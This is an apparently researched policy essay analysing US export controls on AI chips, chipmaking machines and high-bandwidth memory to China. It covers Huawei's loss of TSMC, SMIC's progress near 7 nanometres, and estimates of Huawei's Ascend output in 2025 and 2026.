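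He did expect Beijing to respond with larger subsidies, recruitment of foreign engineers and more hacking, but thought China would need at least a decade to make the most advanced machines in quantity. One of his examples of possible retaliation was China's brief cut in 2010 to exports of rare earths, metals with several uses in chip factories. By 2018 China's share of world rare-earth mining had fallen from 97 to 71 percent, roughly as the demand-side argument predicts when a supplier cuts off its customers. But competitors had appeared mostly in mining, presumably the easier step, and China still processed nearly all of the ore, including ore from American mines.

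### What BIS did in October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the machine half of Khan's proposal with few changes. According to its press release *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules covered factories in China that make logic chips (processors) with the transistor designs typical of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with separate thresholds for two kinds of memory chip. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. BIS would review applications for foreign-owned factories in China case by case, an exception similar to one Khan had suggested. The rules also limited supplies to Chinese makers of chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese factory.

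BIS did what Khan had advised against on finished chips. It required a licence to send an advanced AI chip to any buyer in China and reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the same rule covered online retailers and weapons laboratories. BIS also acted alone, whereas Khan had wanted all the producing countries to impose controls together, and only on items that China could not make for itself.

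In the main 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian research and business to the armed forces, makes it harder to tell which items are meant for forbidden uses. BIS was explaining the limits on American help to Chinese factories, but the point applies to chips too. It counts heavily against Khan's plan, which works only if an exporter can tell a peaceful customer from a military one and keep doing so after delivery.

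The change also had a drawback that his brief helps to explain. A supplier has leverage over a customer as long as it has something left to withhold. By refusing nearly every Chinese buyer of advanced AI chips at once, the United States kept more computing power out of China immediately, but gave up most of the leverage he had wanted from China's dependence.

### The reasons the government gave

Three weeks before the rules appeared, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022) that the United States used to follow a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Rhodium Group later gave the name "sliding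 scale" to the proposal to sell China chips that stay a little better than Huawei's. Under both, China's access improves over time, but under the later proposal the limit rises with Huawei's progress.

Sullivan's aim is a supply-side one because it concerns how far China's technology lags and counts any narrowing of the gap as a loss. He said the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and argued that this showed export controls can wear down an adversary as well as prevent transfers. But Russia is a poor guide to whether a ban helps a domestic chip industry grow, since its own was far smaller than China's.

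In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design and test nuclear weapons and missiles, and watch its own citizens. BIS meant to limit China's ability to obtain the chips and to develop AI for these purposes. It restricted chipmaking machines because they could produce chips for the same uses, and it wrote that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself be contrary to American security.

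All of these reasons are about supply. BIS limited chips to restrict what China can buy and machines to restrict what it can make. Its statement of purposes did not mention American market share, taking customers from Huawei, or the leverage Khan saw in selling. BIS treated lost commerce as a harm to limit, and issued a temporary licence that let some goods for use elsewhere still be made in China, to reduce disruption to the chip supply chain.

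Critics judged the rules by their effect on demand anyway. In the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums traces the idea of chokepoints to articles that Khan and Carrick Flynn published in 2020, and argues that the government based a policy on the idea without testing it. Like American Affairs, he says Chinese firms avoided inferior domestic suppliers until the controls left them no choice. He adds that years of subsidies had achieved little because of this avoidance.

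This objection applies to the machine controls Khan proposed as much as to the chip controls BIS added, since many of the suppliers that gained customers made machines and materials. It therefore challenges the view that a ban on chips helps Huawei but a ban on machines helps no Chinese supplier. However, Baums's evidence is mainly interviews and market comment, which show that Chinese suppliers gained willing customers but not how much their products improved.

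### What the law asks of a control

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the Act's statement of policy, Congress allows export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary. A control must either restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or significantly further US foreign policy. Congress also listed more specific purposes, including preserving US military superiority, protecting human rights, and strengthening the defence industrial base.

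Two further clauses bear directly on AI chips. In one, Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, that such leadership requires American firms to compete in world markets, and that officials must keep checking whether controls are harming that leadership. In the other, Congress recognised that unilateral controls generally work less well when the item is widely available elsewhere, and told officials to limit them to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

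The economic cost depends on how broad the controls are. Baums, in the Stimson Center essay, cites an estimate by an American chamber of commerce in China that US companies would lose $83 billion a year in sales and 124,000 jobs if they lost the entire Chinese market. He also cites Rhodium Group, which put the loss to American makers of chipmaking machines at $1.4 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The first estimate assumes the loss of the whole market, so it is a poor guide to the cost of limiting only AI chips and machines.

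An older procedure turns the point about foreign supply into a formal test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* dates from the law that the 2018 Act replaced, but it was still among BIS's regulations in June 2026. A company that BIS has refused a licence on national security grounds can argue that the refusal is pointless because the buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere. It has to show four things:

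- The item is available in fact, because the buyer's country makes it or can import it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The quality is comparable. The item must meet the technical description in the control list and resemble the American one in function, technological approach, performance and service life.
- The quantity is large enough to make the control ineffective.

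BIS asks the company for evidence of the foreign maker's output (K in the displacement model) and an estimate of market demand (D). The Commerce Secretary decides within four months. If the Secretary agrees that the item is available, the control lapses or the company gets its licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse or the President overrides the finding. After an override, the President has to negotiate with the supplying country's government to end the supply. If Huawei were the supplier, the President would have to ask Beijing to stop Huawei from selling chips in China.

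"Huawei can supply it anyway" is a claim of foreign availability, and the regulation shows what anyone making it has to prove. The quality test compares one item with another. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them, but it is not obvious that a large system of weaker chips is comparable to a smaller system of better ones. On quantity, Chinese buyers in the earlier example want 10 units and Chinese makers can produce 3, so the claim is true of only 3 of the 10. If Chinese makers could produce all 10, China would lose nothing from a ban, and every American chip sold there would displace a Chinese one. The argument that the ban is useless and the argument that sales hurt Huawei therefore both depend on Huawei having enough comparable chips to meet Chinese demand.

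For China, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures sufficient quantity by military needs, which makes the claim easier to prove. Huawei might make enough chips for the armed forces but not enough to supply companies like Alibaba as well. Whether its 2025 output would have been enough depends on what counts as a military need. If military-civil fusion makes the whole Chinese AI industry available to the military, as BIS's reasoning in 2022 implies, the quantity required is close to total demand, and Huawei's output fell far short of that.

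Nvidia could not have used the procedure against the 2022 rule anyway. The procedure covers only items that BIS controls under the legal heading of national security, and BIS placed the AI chips under regional stability, even though it justified the rule by national security throughout. Officials therefore receive the argument that Huawei can fill the gap as policy advice, which the Act's clause on unilateral controls supports but which they have no deadline to answer.

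### Market share as a ground for controls

The dispute over whether security policy should protect American sales is older than AI chips. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, a report on the law in force before 2018, describes two camps. One wanted looser controls because lost sales and jobs weaken American industries and eventually American security. The other held that security must come first. The 2018 Act gives some support to both. It requires officials to weigh competitiveness, so lost sales are a proper reason for restraint. It does not list winning foreign markets among the purposes of a control, though one purpose it does list, strengthening the defence industrial base, comes close.

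Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, wants to keep controls narrow. In CSIS's *Export Controls*, an essay written in 2026 after BIS had begun to license the H200 case by case, he argues that the controls began as a response to specific worries about Chinese AI. Since then, he says, Washington has also used them to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. He opposes restricting H200 exports to get Nvidia to make more chips for American customers. The Institute for Progress had objected to the sales because Chinese orders draw on scarce supply. Howell answers that the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newer product for American buyers, use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, so stopping one would not yield more of the other. He adds that Washington began to give up directing the prices and operations of transport and telephone companies in the 1970s because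 markets did better.

His point about supply is weaker than it looks. He also reports that Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for its newer chips, which it would hardly need to do if they shared no supplies with the H200. He compares the H200 only with Vera Rubin, but Blackwell, the generation between them, is closer to the H200 in manufacturing process and memory, so it competes more directly with the H200 for the same supplies.

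The comparison with transport fails for a different reason. An airline and its passengers bear most of the consequences of a fare, so they can be left to agree on it. If an exported chip ends up in a weapons programme, the harm falls on people who took no part in the sale, and the price doesn't reflect it. Baums thinks the controls do more harm than good, but he grants in his Stimson Center essay that in the abstract they make exporters take account of such harm. The Institute for Progress's objection is also about security. It concerns how much computing power American developers get, and would hold even if Nvidia earned the same either way.

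Howell's principle also counts against a main argument for selling the H200. If Washington should not use export licences to decide who wins a market, it should not use them to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei either. Howell does not address this in his essay, although he makes the demand-side complaint that the controls led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency.

Market share is a proper ground for deciding export controls when it is a means to security and the link can be tested. The claim that Huawei will have fewer chips to supply to the Chinese military in five years if it loses orders meets that standard, whether or not it is true, but the claim that Nvidia should have the Chinese market because it makes the best chips does not. The argument that Chinese sales pay for American research is a middle case. Congress's clause on technological leadership covers it, but supporters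 of the argument would have to show that research would shrink without those sales. That is hard to show while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers.

Officials have seldom separated economic grounds from security grounds. Khan warned against using controls for purely economic ends, partly because that would invite retaliation, but he also suggested offering Beijing looser limits on machines if it ended its chip subsidies. In the speech that announced the goal of a larger lead, Sullivan said that keeping America's edge in technology was both a domestic and a national security issue. An official who accepts that can cite security as a reason to allow or block almost any sale.

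## Huawei after it lost its Taiwanese manufacturer

Supporters of both justifications cite what happened to Huawei after US rules cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Those who argue from demand say the cutoff pushed Huawei into building a Chinese supply chain it would otherwise never have wanted, while those who argue from supply say it left Huawei with chips years behind Nvidia's.

This case differs from a ban on selling Nvidia chips because Huawei is the customer that lost its supplier, and the Chinese company that may gain is SMIC. It therefore tests whether new orders made SMIC a better manufacturer, and Huawei's sales are only indirect evidence of that.

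### The listing of 2019 and the rules of 2020

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. According to Gregory Allen's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (CSIS, 2023), the stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and repeatedly lied to US officials. Officials also had national security concerns about 5G mobile networks, which they extended to chips only later.

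The listing did not stop Huawei from getting advanced chips. Intel, Qualcomm and other American firms kept selling Huawei chips they made outside the United States, which included many of their products and which the rule did not cover. Huawei's design subsidiary, HiSilicon, used American software to design replacements for other American chips, and TSMC made them in factories that relied heavily on American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that American firms were losing revenue because Huawei was replacing their chips with its own. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, called this an "indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology.

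Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need an American licence if American technology went into making it. In May 2020 BIS revised the rule to cover chips that HiSilicon designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' foreign-made chips, and it stockpiled them. In August BIS extended the rule to every chip made with American technology and sold to Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the next month.

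Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year. It also sold off most of its consumer phone business and a server business, which let it save its stock of chips for network equipment and premium phones.

### How SMIC gained a customer

TSMC was making 90 percent of Huawei's chips in 2019, according to 鉅亨網's *徐直軍談華為晶片突圍路*, a Taiwanese report on a 2026 talk by Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen. In March 2020 Huawei's leaders decided that the company had to get involved in making chips itself. Xu called 15 May 2020, when BIS revised the foreign direct product rule, the darkest day in HiSilicon's history.

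Huawei turned to SMIC, but the United States soon restricted SMIC too. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2020 and said it would presume denial of licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. Allen explains that this wording stopped very little, because nearly all the machines that can make such chips can also make older ones. Suppliers pointed this out in their licence applications, which BIS often approved. Between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis that Allen cites, BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC worth nearly $42 billion. Industry sources told CSIS that BIS did not typically deny applications for SMIC's most advanced factories until after August 2021.

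SMIC did lose access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print finer patterns than older equipment and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. ASML was about to ship some to China when the Dutch government reportedly agreed, in early 2020, to block the sales. SMIC used older lithography machines instead. TSMC had also made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, in 2018, but production with EUV is faster and more reliable.

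By July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips for mining cryptocurrency. A phone processor is harder to make because it contains a lot of dense memory. SMIC made one for Huawei's Mate60 Pro, which went on sale in August 2023. Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, roughly half of them with the new processor, so SMIC had a customer for about 20 million of its most advanced chips.

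### The AI chips and the dies from TSMC

TSMC made the original Ascend 910, Huawei's AI chip, in 2019. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from spring 2025, says that Huawei then took two years to move production to mainland China, where by 2022 it was making the 910B, a slight improvement on the original. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a 2024 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, says that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers for Ascend dies by October 2024.

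But TSMC was still making dies for Huawei without knowing it. Fortune (2024) reported that TechInsights, a research firm, had found a TSMC-made processor in one of Huawei's AI chips, and that TSMC had cut off clients it accused of secretly passing chips to Huawei. Patel and colleagues named Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as one route. They estimated the quantity at thousands of wafers, which they considered small compared with SMIC's production.

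Later estimates were much larger. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, CSIS) cites reports that Huawei used shell companies to get 2 million dies for its Ascend 910 chips. The highest estimate is nearly 3 million dies for 2023 and 2024 together.

Three million dies would be enough for 1.5 million of Huawei's later chip, the Ascend 910C, which uses two dies. McGuire's high case for Huawei's 2025 output is 400,000 chips, which would need at most 800,000 dies. On these figures, Huawei could have filled every Ascend order of 2025 with dies from TSMC and had most of the stock left. The real margin was smaller, because Huawei had probably used some of the dies in 2024 and some must have been faulty. Even so, Huawei's sales can't be used to infer how many good AI dies SMIC was making, because the 910Cs that buyers chose over Nvidia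 chips in 2025 may have contained dies made in Taiwan.

### Whether the cut-off made Huawei faster

ITIF treats Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence that the controls backfired. After losing TSMC, Huawei moved production home, released the 910B, and was about to release the 910C, with a 910D in development. ITIF reported that analysts expected these chips to match Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. It also cited Chinese rivals such as Biren and MetaX, and SMIC, which was reportedly close to making 5-nanometre chips. ITIF attributes this progress to Chinese companies having a stronger incentive to replace American suppliers and a larger market in which to do it.

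ITIF does not mention the TSMC dies, which weaken this evidence. To the extent that the 910C contained them, it showed that Huawei could get round the controls but revealed little about what Chinese factories had learned. The forecast of parity has also proved inaccurate. According to *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026), Huawei's most powerful chip in November 2026, the Ascend 950, delivered about half the performance of the H100.

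ITIF also uses the Huawei case to argue against banning sales of AI chips, but the 2020 rules were a different kind of control. They cut off Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing, which ITIF supports withholding from China, and did not ban the sale of American AI chips to Huawei's customers. ITIF praises the limits on chipmaking machines, saying it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish", and adds that the machines remain a chokepoint in the near term. Lack of access to them is also the usual explanation for Huawei's weak chips.

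Huawei's own executives seem to agree with ITIF, whose *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs* (2026) publicised a remark by Xu, Huawei's chairman. Xu made the remark in an interview in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost on 29 May 2026, according to 鄭's Hong Kong news report *「感謝美國」逼出中國半導體產業鏈 華為徐直軍：我們勢頭好得很*. He said that Huawei and the Chinese industry would not have done such a thing if the United States had not forced them. He was "grateful to the US for enabling our country’s semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", as translated in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the New York Times in October 2026 to pass on his thanks to Trump.

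Xu was answering a question about LogicFolding, a technique Huawei had announced that week. It splits a chip's circuits between two stacked layers, so signals travel shorter distances and more transistors fit in the same area without a finer process node. Huawei says the technique raised a processor's clock speed from 2.6 to 3.1 gigahertz, and in September 2026 the company released a phone that uses it. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, said the company might not have taken this route if it had had EUV machines. *韬定律，终于亮剑了* (朱, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, quotes her and also reports objections. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said TSMC had had the technology for ten years, and a former Huawei engineer said it was common in the industry.

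LogicFolding is probably the clearest example of the controls leading Huawei to invent something. It also compensates for worse machines, and Huawei would have chosen better ones if it could. In the account of 2020 in which he described the darkest day, Xu said making chips brought no happiness at all, because Huawei was repeating what others had done ten years earlier.

Executives' thanks are weak evidence. A company under sanctions gains if Washington believes that sanctions fail, and praise for the Chinese supply chain pleases a government that subsidises it. Ren said the opposite when it suited Huawei. In June 2025, when Washington was warning companies not to use Ascend chips, he said that the United States overstated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were still one generation behind (The Star, *Huawei founder Ren remains optimistic despite US curbs*, 2025).

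The reply to ITIF is that if Huawei still designs chips well, the weakness of its AI chips must come mostly from the factories. Allen judged in 2023 that HiSilicon's design work had not deteriorated, since the Mate60 Pro's processor was at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation. With that phone, Huawei was back at the 7 nanometres it had reached in 2018, but TSMC had moved on to 5 in 2020. Xu said in autumn 2026 that China's manufacturing technology still limits Huawei's individual chips, according to 界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, the record of a press round table.

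Allen wrote that SMIC had advanced despite rules meant to push it back, and that the effects of the 2019 and 2020 measures on Huawei were quickly fading. He argued that Chinese progress can show that controls are missing some of their aims without showing that they are useless. The controls could have both hurt Huawei as a designer and helped SMIC as a manufacturer, so the harder question is how much they helped SMIC.

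### What SMIC owed to Huawei's orders

A large customer can help a foundry by paying for machines and by giving its engineers practice. In 2021, SMIC needed the practice. Allen says SMIC already had the equipment for complex 7-nanometre chips but lacked the skill to run it reliably in volume. Huawei's phone processor was a good way to acquire that skill, because it was difficult to make and Huawei wanted millions. The demand-side argument fits this stage of the case well.

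Huawei's orders cannot explain all of SMIC's progress. SMIC had been developing the process it used for the Mate60 Pro since at least early 2020, when TSMC was still making Huawei's chips, and SMIC's first 7-nanometre customers were in cryptocurrency. CSIS's industry sources say SMIC also had a good deal of foreign technical advice. At most, then, Huawei's business explains the step from mining chips in 2022 to phone processors in 2023. Without Huawei, another Chinese designer might have given SMIC some of the same practice, though probably in smaller volumes and with easier chips.

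The effect of the lost machines appeared after that step. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues put SMIC about five years behind TSMC and reported rumours that few of its large AI dies worked properly. They thought China's advanced factories would lose money without subsidies. At the end of 2025, McGuire still put SMIC's limit at 7 nanometres. By then SMIC had Huawei's phone and AI business, and other Chinese designers were waiting for capacity, so a shortage of customers can't explain the lack of progress.

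YMTC, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, is a rough comparison. From about 2019 it had more than 800 staff working full time on removing American suppliers from its factories, and it formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. When the rules of October 2022 cut off its American equipment, it still had to abandon plans for a more advanced memory chip, at least for a time. ITIF reports that YMTC later produced memory comparable to its Korean rivals', but the setback suggests that even a motivated company with a three-year start could not replace foreign machines quickly.

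Huawei used its money to expand manufacturing capacity where it could buy the machines. SemiAnalysis estimated that a network of factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. Many of the factories were not on the Entity List, and some of these were across the street from factories that were.

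This spending is the case's best support for the claim that the cut-off accelerated China's chip industry. Huawei would have had little reason to build factories if it could still have ordered from TSMC. But the factories depended on foreign machines, and Huawei paid for the factories with government help as well as its own revenue. Patel and colleagues put its state funding in the previous year at $30 billion. Nvidia sales that took some of Huawei's orders would therefore have done little to slow construction while the state was paying, but blocking sales of the machines would have slowed it however many orders Huawei had.

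By autumn 2026 Huawei said it could not make enough chips. Xu told journalists at the round table that supply had replaced demand as the main obstacle to selling more Ascend chips. He said Huawei would deliver whatever it could make and had no plans for a broad push abroad because it was far from meeting demand at home. These statements call for some caution, since Huawei may have wanted to press its suppliers to expand faster, but a company with unsold stock would gain nothing by telling customers they had to wait. Huawei therefore looks like the sold-out maker in the displacement model.

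### Where other companies turned

Huawei is unusual among companies on the Entity List. It spends more than $27 billion a year on research, according to Stan, and it had its own chip designers when the controls began. The Federal Reserve research on how Chinese firms replaced American suppliers is therefore a useful check on the Huawei example.

In 2019, Huawei first responded by moving orders from American chip companies to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, which fits the finding that firms under US controls turn to suppliers outside the United States. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, got the business only when the 2020 rules covered foreign factories that used American machines. Lu Feng, a professor at Peking University, hoped that controls would shift orders to Chinese firms across the industry. In *面对美国的科技脱钩,中国必须建立集成电路的产业基础*, he urged Beijing to get Chinese chip firms to buy from one another, and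 argued that American controls would make that choice easier.

A control is therefore more likely to shift orders to Chinese suppliers when it leaves few foreign ones available. Few companies outside the United States and China sell advanced AI chips, so a ban on Nvidia and AMD pushes Chinese buyers to Huawei more directly than the 2019 listing pushed Huawei to SMIC.

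## Limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory

Chinese suppliers gain orders when a control leaves few foreign suppliers to buy from, and the limits on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leave very few. Unlike a ban on Nvidia's chips, these limits also lower K, the most that Chinese chipmakers can produce in a year.

The US government has kept its limits on chipmaking machines while loosening those on finished chips. In June 2026, six months after Trump approved sales of the H200, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee that the machine controls were crucial to America's technological edge, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

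### Why SMIC stays near 7 nanometres

A factory builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a thin film, prints a pattern on the film with light, etches away the unwanted material and inspects the result. The printing step limits how small the transistors can be, because shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. SMIC prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. It has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength about fourteen times shorter.

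SMIC gets round this by printing a single layer in several passes, each filling gaps left by the one before. Every pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs rise and more dies fail. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI and its hardware, expects this method to take SMIC no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should add about 20 percent, but TSMC is improving too, and Epoch AI expects it to keep fitting roughly twice as many transistors in the same area.

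Defects do more damage to large dies, because a bigger area is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, then

share of dies that work = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of those work, only 12 percent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work in the same factory. AI chips use large dies, so a factory that makes phone processors well enough can still make AI chips badly.

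Huawei seems to have used smaller dies in its latest chip, the Ascend 950, to lose fewer of them to defects. The 950 has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while its predecessor, the 910C, has two of about 665. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the change would raise the share of working dies from 18 to 35 percent, and each wafer would also hold more dies. However, the 950 is slower, and McGuire points out that its TPP is lower than the 910C's.

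SMIC can still buy many DUV machines. SemiAnalysis notes that the NXT:1980, an ASML model that China is allowed to import, can print 7-nanometre chips. It also found that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all, and that Chinese factories use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The extra machines let SMIC make more 7-nanometre chips but don't let it move far beyond that node. The controls therefore limit the quality of Chinese chips more than the quantity.

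### What HBM does in an AI chip

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can send it data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) can keep up because thousands of short wires in a silicon base connect it to the processor. Memory speed matters most when a model is writing an answer, because the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again and again. Reading a user's question takes more calculation and less memory traffic.

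Huawei can finish an AI chip without HBM, but the chip is more limited. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor. The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR's delivers 1.6. Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. Huawei markets the 950PR for processing prompts.

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market. BIS announced its control on sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required compliance by 31 December. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month. In all, Chinese firms collected about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. BIS thus gave Huawei enough notice to put off the effect of the control for more than a year.

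HBM can also enter China inside other products. SemiAnalysis reported that, after the control took effect, distributors sent HBM to China attached to chips that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. McGuire notes that the H200 contains a type of HBM that US rules bar from export to China on its own, so each approved H200 brings in memory that China can't yet make well.

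### How many chips Huawei made in 2025

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. *AS Sebut Huawei China Hanya Sanggup Produksi 200.000 Chip AI Tahun Ini* (2025), an Indonesian report on the hearing, says he also warned against a false sense of security, since China was spending heavily to catch up. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave the press figures of 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis put the total at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs.

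The SemiAnalysis figure is higher mainly because it counts everything Huawei could assemble, including dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Kessler's figure may estimate only what Chinese factories could add without the stock of TSMC dies, but that is a guess. He was defending his agency's controls, which gave him some reason to prefer a low number, although a higher one would have better supported his warning. SemiAnalysis rejected 200,000, arguing that SMIC needed only a small part of its advanced capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies.

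McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, which does not match the firm's own report of September 2025. In that report, SemiAnalysis forecast that China's own memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

Later evidence favours the higher number for 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, though it draws on some of the same data as SemiAnalysis. *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, from Taiwan's UDN, summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with Huawei expected it to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. That was double the number for 2025, which implies about 750,000 that year. A physical inspection also found TSMC dies and Korean memory inside the 910C, as one would expect from SemiAnalysis's account.

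Even 800,000 chips would have fallen far short of Chinese demand. The research firm TechInsights estimated that China needed about 1.5 million AI chips in 2024, according to UDN's *美商務部談出口管制 限縮華為AI晶片產量*.

### Dies or memory

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, once its foreign memory ran out. Instead it has roughly doubled. Epoch AI's estimate for the year shows where the memory came from:

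| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM, and some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative, and Huawei does not say who makes its memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, so the 240,000 figure could be too high.

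Huawei's 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output for the year equals about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about Chinese HBM. It forecast enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000, though Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis was wrong about what Huawei would do without HBM. It had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used slower memory in half of its chips.

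Prices suggest that HBM is very scarce in China. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes grey-market HBM selling there for several times the normal price. Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT chip by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Beijing's requests in its 2025 trade talks with Washington also hint at the shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, it asked for looser limits on HBM but not for access to TSMC or better lithography machines.

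Other evidence suggests that the limit is die production. UDN reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the only problem with Chinese AI chips was too little production, and that advanced manufacturing capacity was the most serious gap for 2026 to 2028. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three at TSMC. Tom's Hardware also notes that making more wafers for Huawei's AI chips would leave fewer for SMIC's other customers.

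The 950PR is the best test of whether dies were plentiful. It doesn't use scarce HBM, and Huawei says it can sell whatever it makes. If SMIC had a large surplus of dies, Huawei could have paired more of them with slower memory and sold more than 750,000. It apparently did not, which suggests it was also short of dies or of the slower memory.

The number of wafers Huawei needs depends heavily on SMIC's yields. Adamson and colleagues cited estimates that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI dies work. Epoch AI's table implies about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, with two dies each, and a standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of that size. At a 20 percent yield, each wafer provides enough working dies for 14 chips, so Huawei would need roughly 6,400 wafers a month. That is about a fifth of the 30,000 advanced wafers a month that UDN gives for China in 2025. At a 5 percent yield, Huawei would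 need roughly 25,000 a month, which would leave little for anyone else.

Most likely, HBM limits Huawei's best chips, which are used to train models and generate answers, while dies limit its total output more than SemiAnalysis supposed. Both are limits on supply, not demand, as Huawei acknowledged at its September event, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

The memory shortage also qualifies the argument that a ban raises a sold-out chipmaker's profits. Huawei's prices rose sharply in 2026, but so did the cost of the memory in its chips. Part of the extra revenue therefore went to grey-market sellers of Korean HBM, who are unlikely to spend it on Chinese chip factories.

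### What SMIC and CXMT are adding

SMIC's published capacity figures are a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* puts its capacity at 1.12 million wafers a month in September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier. That total covers all its factories, most of which make older chips, and is measured in eight-inch wafers, which are smaller than those used in advanced factories. For 7 nanometres and below, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. UDN reports a Chinese plan to pass 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, which would be more than sixteen times the output of 2025.

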